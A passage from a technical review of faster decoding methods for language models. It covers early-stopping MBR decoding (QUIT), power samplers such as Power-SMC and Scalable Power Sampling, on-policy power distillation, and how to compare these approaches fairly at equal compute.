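The averaged reference kept 85% of the improvement over beam search, and the two-step version kept 97%. Both still took about 30 times as long as beam search. The method also requires a utility that represents each text separately, so it can't use BLEURT, which encodes the candidate and the reference together.

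### Generating fewer candidates

Faster scoring doesn't reduce the compute needed to generate samples. According to *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), the compute for fast MBR methods grows with U × N log N + G × N, where U is the compute for one comparison, G the compute for generating one output and N the number of samples. The compute for beam search grows with G × B, where B is the beam size. If N is much larger than B, MBR decoding would need far more compute than beam search even if comparisons needed none.

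Chen and colleagues therefore stop generating when more candidates seem unlikely to help. Their method, QUIT, adds eight candidates at a time, runs MBR decoding on all the candidates so far and records the winner's score. After a window of several batches, it compares the highest and lowest of these winning scores. If they differ by at most 0.001, it returns the current winner. Otherwise it starts a new window, up to a limit of 512 candidates.

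The tests covered 19 language pairs from two years of the WMT translation competition. The times below are averages per passage over all three models, and the XCOMET scores are for Qwen3-8B on the 2024 data. The low-rank method computes an eighth of the comparisons and estimates the rest.

| Method | Generation | Scoring | Total | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MBR, 512 candidates | 53.52 s | 1.40 s | 54.92 s | 75.20 |
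| Low-rank method | 53.52 s | 0.53 s | 54.05 s | 75.16 |
| Cheng and Vlachos's pruning | 53.52 s | 0.33 s | 53.85 s | 75.19 |
| QUIT, window of 16 batches | 39.58 s | 0.88 s | 40.46 s | 75.18 |
| QUIT, window of 8 batches | 24.69 s | 0.43 s | 25.13 s | 74.97 |
| QUIT, window of 4 batches | 12.95 s | 0.14 s | 13.08 s | 74.62 |

Pruning removed three quarters of the scoring time but only 2% of the total time. QUIT with a window of eight batches more than halved the total time and lowered quality by about 0.2 XCOMET points for this model. A stable score is an imperfect sign that it is safe to stop. When Chen and colleagues tested how well stability ranked cases by the resulting change in quality, the prediction rejection ratio averaged between 0.35 and 0.38, where 1 is perfect.

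QUIT also works with best-of-N, where a separate scorer rates each translation from its source alone. Here the extra candidates sometimes made the results worse, probably because the system chose translations that the scorer overrated. For the translation model Hy-MT2 on the 2024 data, stopping early with the shortest window was nine times as fast as scoring all 512 candidates. This lowered the scorer's rating from 0.837 to 0.829 but raised chrF++, a variant of chrF that also matches words, from 47.7 to 48.8. A language model that marked translation errors also rated the results of stopping early as better. For the other two models, the independent metrics gave conflicting results about whether stopping early was better.

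### Faster power samplers

Sampling from the power distribution was also slow. Karan and Du's sampler revises one draft repeatedly, and each revision must finish before the next begins. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, found that it took 10 to 43 times as long as ordinary sampling, depending on the model and task.

Two faster methods generate the text from left to right and correct the low-temperature distribution on the way. In the earlier toy model, they need to raise the probability of starting with a from 16.5%, at a temperature of 1/4, to 61.2%, under the power distribution with α = 4. The missing factor for a first token is the sum of its continuations' probabilities, each raised to the fourth power. Here a has one certain continuation, and b has two with a probability of 0.5 each:

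- for a: 1⁴ = 1
- for b: 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁴ = 0.125

Multiplying the low-temperature probabilities by these factors gives 0.165 for a and 0.835 × 0.125 = 0.104 for b. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a the correct probability, 61.2%.

A real model has too many possible continuations to add up. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, estimate the missing factor by looking ahead. At each decision, their system takes the eight most probable options and samples eight continuations of each. For each option, it raises the continuations' probabilities to the power α − 1 and averages the results. This average approaches the missing factor as the number of continuations grows. Dividing one estimate by a sum of others introduces a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n continuations. A standard correction, the jackknife, recomputes the result with each continuation left out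 in turn and combines the results so that the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n². Leaving out this correction lowered accuracy by 4.3% on average. Considering only eight options and limiting how far the system looks ahead add further errors, which the jackknife doesn't remove.

Power-SMC writes 64 drafts in parallel at a temperature of 1/4 and weights each one by looking back at its tokens so far, rather than looking ahead. After each token, it raises every next-token probability to the power α and multiplies the draft's weight by the sum of the results. In the toy model, the second step multiplies the weight of a draft starting with a by 1, and that of a draft starting with b by 0.125. When a few drafts hold most of the weight, the system copies them and drops some of the others. At the end, it picks one draft at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Azizi and colleagues prove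 that, among methods that don't look ahead, sampling at a temperature of 1/α is the only choice for which each step's factor doesn't depend on the token drawn.

Early differences in weight can eliminate good drafts before their reasoning has developed. Power-SMC therefore raises α gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens. In tests with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 74.0% without this gradual increase, and to 72.6% without copying and dropping drafts.

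The table gives Azizi and colleagues' figures for accuracy on MATH500 and time relative to ordinary sampling. They use Ji and colleagues' time for Scalable Power Sampling instead of measuring it themselves.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Time | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 1.00 | 49.6% | 1.00 |
| Low temperature | 62.8% | 1.24 | 69.0% | 1.00 |
| Most probable of 64 samples | 67.0% | – | 71.4% | – |
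| Karan and Du's sampler | 70.6% | 28.3 | 74.8% | 18.2 |
| Scalable Power Sampling | 70.8% | 2.5–3.5 | 75.8% | 2.5–3.5 |
| Power-SMC | **71.5%** | 1.61 | **76.1%** | 1.46 |

In their own tests, Ji and colleagues cut the time per MATH500 problem with Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 2.5 minutes to 0.22 minutes. Neither fast method was less accurate on MATH500 than the slow one.

Power-SMC has low latency but uses a lot of computation. It runs the model on 64 drafts at every step, so it generates roughly 64 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, while Karan and Du's sampler generated about nine times as many. Power-SMC is fast because a graphics processor working on a single text leaves most of its capacity idle, and the extra drafts use that capacity. A busy service that already processes many users' requests together has much less idle capacity, so the processor time per answer there could be closer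 to 64 times that of ordinary sampling than to 1.5 times.

### Training the choice into the model

A developer can generate the extra samples once, during training. In MBR distillation, the system runs MBR decoding on many source sentences and then trains the model on the chosen translations, so that the model produces similar ones in a single pass. Vamvas and Sennrich cite Finkelstein and colleagues (2023) and Yang and colleagues (2023) for this line of work. Preference training also uses the translations that MBR decoding did not choose. In the earlier example with four texts, it would teach the model to make B, the MBR choice, more probable relative to A. Both methods also build any bias in the utility into the weights, so a user can no longer avoid it by choosing a different metric.

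Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, do the same for the power distribution. They credit Tomihari and Sato (2026) with an earlier method that trains a model on stored outputs of a power sampler. Their own method, On-Policy Power Distillation (OPPD), has the model learn from texts it writes during training.

1. The model being trained writes 16 answers to a question at a temperature of 1/4, in blocks of 64 tokens.
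2. A frozen copy of the original model computes the probability of each new block.
3. As in Power-SMC, the system uses these probabilities to weight the answers, copying some and dropping others.
4. Training makes the finished answers more probable, in proportion to a weight that also comes from these probabilities.

The method doesn't use reference answers. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps on GSM8K, with two questions per step. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one answer.

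| Temperature | Model | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Untrained | 50.3 | 59.3 |
| 1 | After OPPD | 73.3 | 86.5 |
| 1/4 | Untrained | 70.1 | 76.1 |
| 1/4 | After OPPD | **78.5** | **91.1** |

At a temperature of 1, OPPD adds 23.0 and 27.3 points, but lowering the temperature provides most of the gain on MATH500 without any training. If the temperature is already low, OPPD adds 8.4 and 15.0 points. Two further training runs scored slightly higher on both benchmarks at the low temperature.

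On 250 MATH500 problems, the untrained model solved 66.8% with one answer and 79.2% with a 16-draft power sampler. The trained model solved 78.4% with one answer, a gain 94% as large as the sampler's. Running the sampler on the trained model added only 1.6 points. Training generated 300 × 2 × 16 = 9,600 answers. Using the trained model with one answer instead of the sampler saves 15 answers per question, so the savings match the answers generated for training after 640 questions. Including the compute for scoring answers and updating weights raises that number, but it is still low for a widely used model.

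The gain depends on the model. Llama 3.1 8B gained only about three points on each benchmark at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature had barely helped it either, which suggests it had little to gain from sharpening.

### Comparisons at equal cost

Many published comparisons give one rule far more computation than another. Tomov and colleagues compared a Bayes rule that uses 20 samples with greedy decoding, which generates one output. They also compared the Bayes rule with choosing the lowest-risk sample, which is a fairer comparison because both rules chose from the same 20 samples. When Daheim and colleagues averaged over model weights, they matched the number of outputs and comparisons but not the computation used for training.

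Studies have rarely compared power samplers with a strong alternative at equal compute. Azizi and colleagues gave best-of-N the same 64 candidates as Power-SMC, but selected among them by the model's own probability, which is a poor guide for choosing among answers to the same question. They didn't test majority voting. Ji and colleagues did, and with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vote among 16 answers solved 78.9% of MATH500, while their power sampler solved 75.8% with up to 64 continuations at each decision. With Qwen2.5-7B, the vote solved 67.0% and the power sampler solved 70.8%.

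Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues came closer to a matched test of training methods by training Qwen3-8B with OPPD and with GRPO for the same number of steps and the same 9,600 answers. OPPD scored 3.8 points higher on MATH500 and 4.0 higher on GSM8K, each a difference of between one and two standard errors. GRPO got no training signal from 39% of the questions, because all 16 answers to each one received the same reward. Both training runs were short, so GRPO might do better with a larger budget.

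The computation used for extra samples could instead run a larger model. A model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it writes, so 20 answers from a model with 7 billion parameters take about as much computation as one answer of the same length from a model with 140 billion, and 100 answers take about as much as one from a model with 700 billion.

The results of Ji and colleagues allow a rough comparison between a small model with power sampling and a larger model without it. Qwen2.5-7B with power sampling solved 70.8% of MATH500 and 34.9% of GPQA Diamond, while Qwen2.5-32B, with one low-temperature answer, solved 68.2% and 41.4%. The smaller model was slightly ahead on mathematics and clearly behind on science. It most likely also used more computation, because the larger model needs only about 4.6 times as much per token, and the power sampler's extra continuations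 probably require much more than that. The programming results vary too much between studies for this comparison. With ordinary sampling, the same 7-billion-parameter model solved 32.9% of HumanEval in tests by Ji and colleagues and 64.0% in tests by Azizi and colleagues.

In translation, the choice of model mattered far more than the number of samples. Qwen3-8B with 512 candidates and MBR decoding scored 75.2 on XCOMET in the 2024 tests by Chen and colleagues. TranslateGemma, a specialised 12-billion-parameter model, scored 85.0 even when QUIT stopped it early and cut its total time by four fifths. Generating all 512 candidates added only 0.2 points. Chen and colleagues didn't test a single greedy translation from either model, so the results don't show how much the first few dozen samples improved the scores.

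A fair test would give each approach the same total computation and let it use that in the best way. If one method can sample 16 answers of 1,000 tokens, another can have the same model write one line of reasoning of up to 16,000 tokens, provided the model was trained to use that length. The single long answer would take much longer because the model must write its tokens one after another, so the test should report the delay as well as the total computation. A larger model should get the same total, and the count should include every call to a judge, a reward model or a converter. The test should also include voting wherever answers are easy to match. Each method needs its temperature and other settings chosen on separate questions, and repeating the test with different totals would show whether a rule that leads with four samples still leads with 100. For a distilled model, the computation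 per answer, including training, depends on how many questions it will answer before a newer model replaces it.
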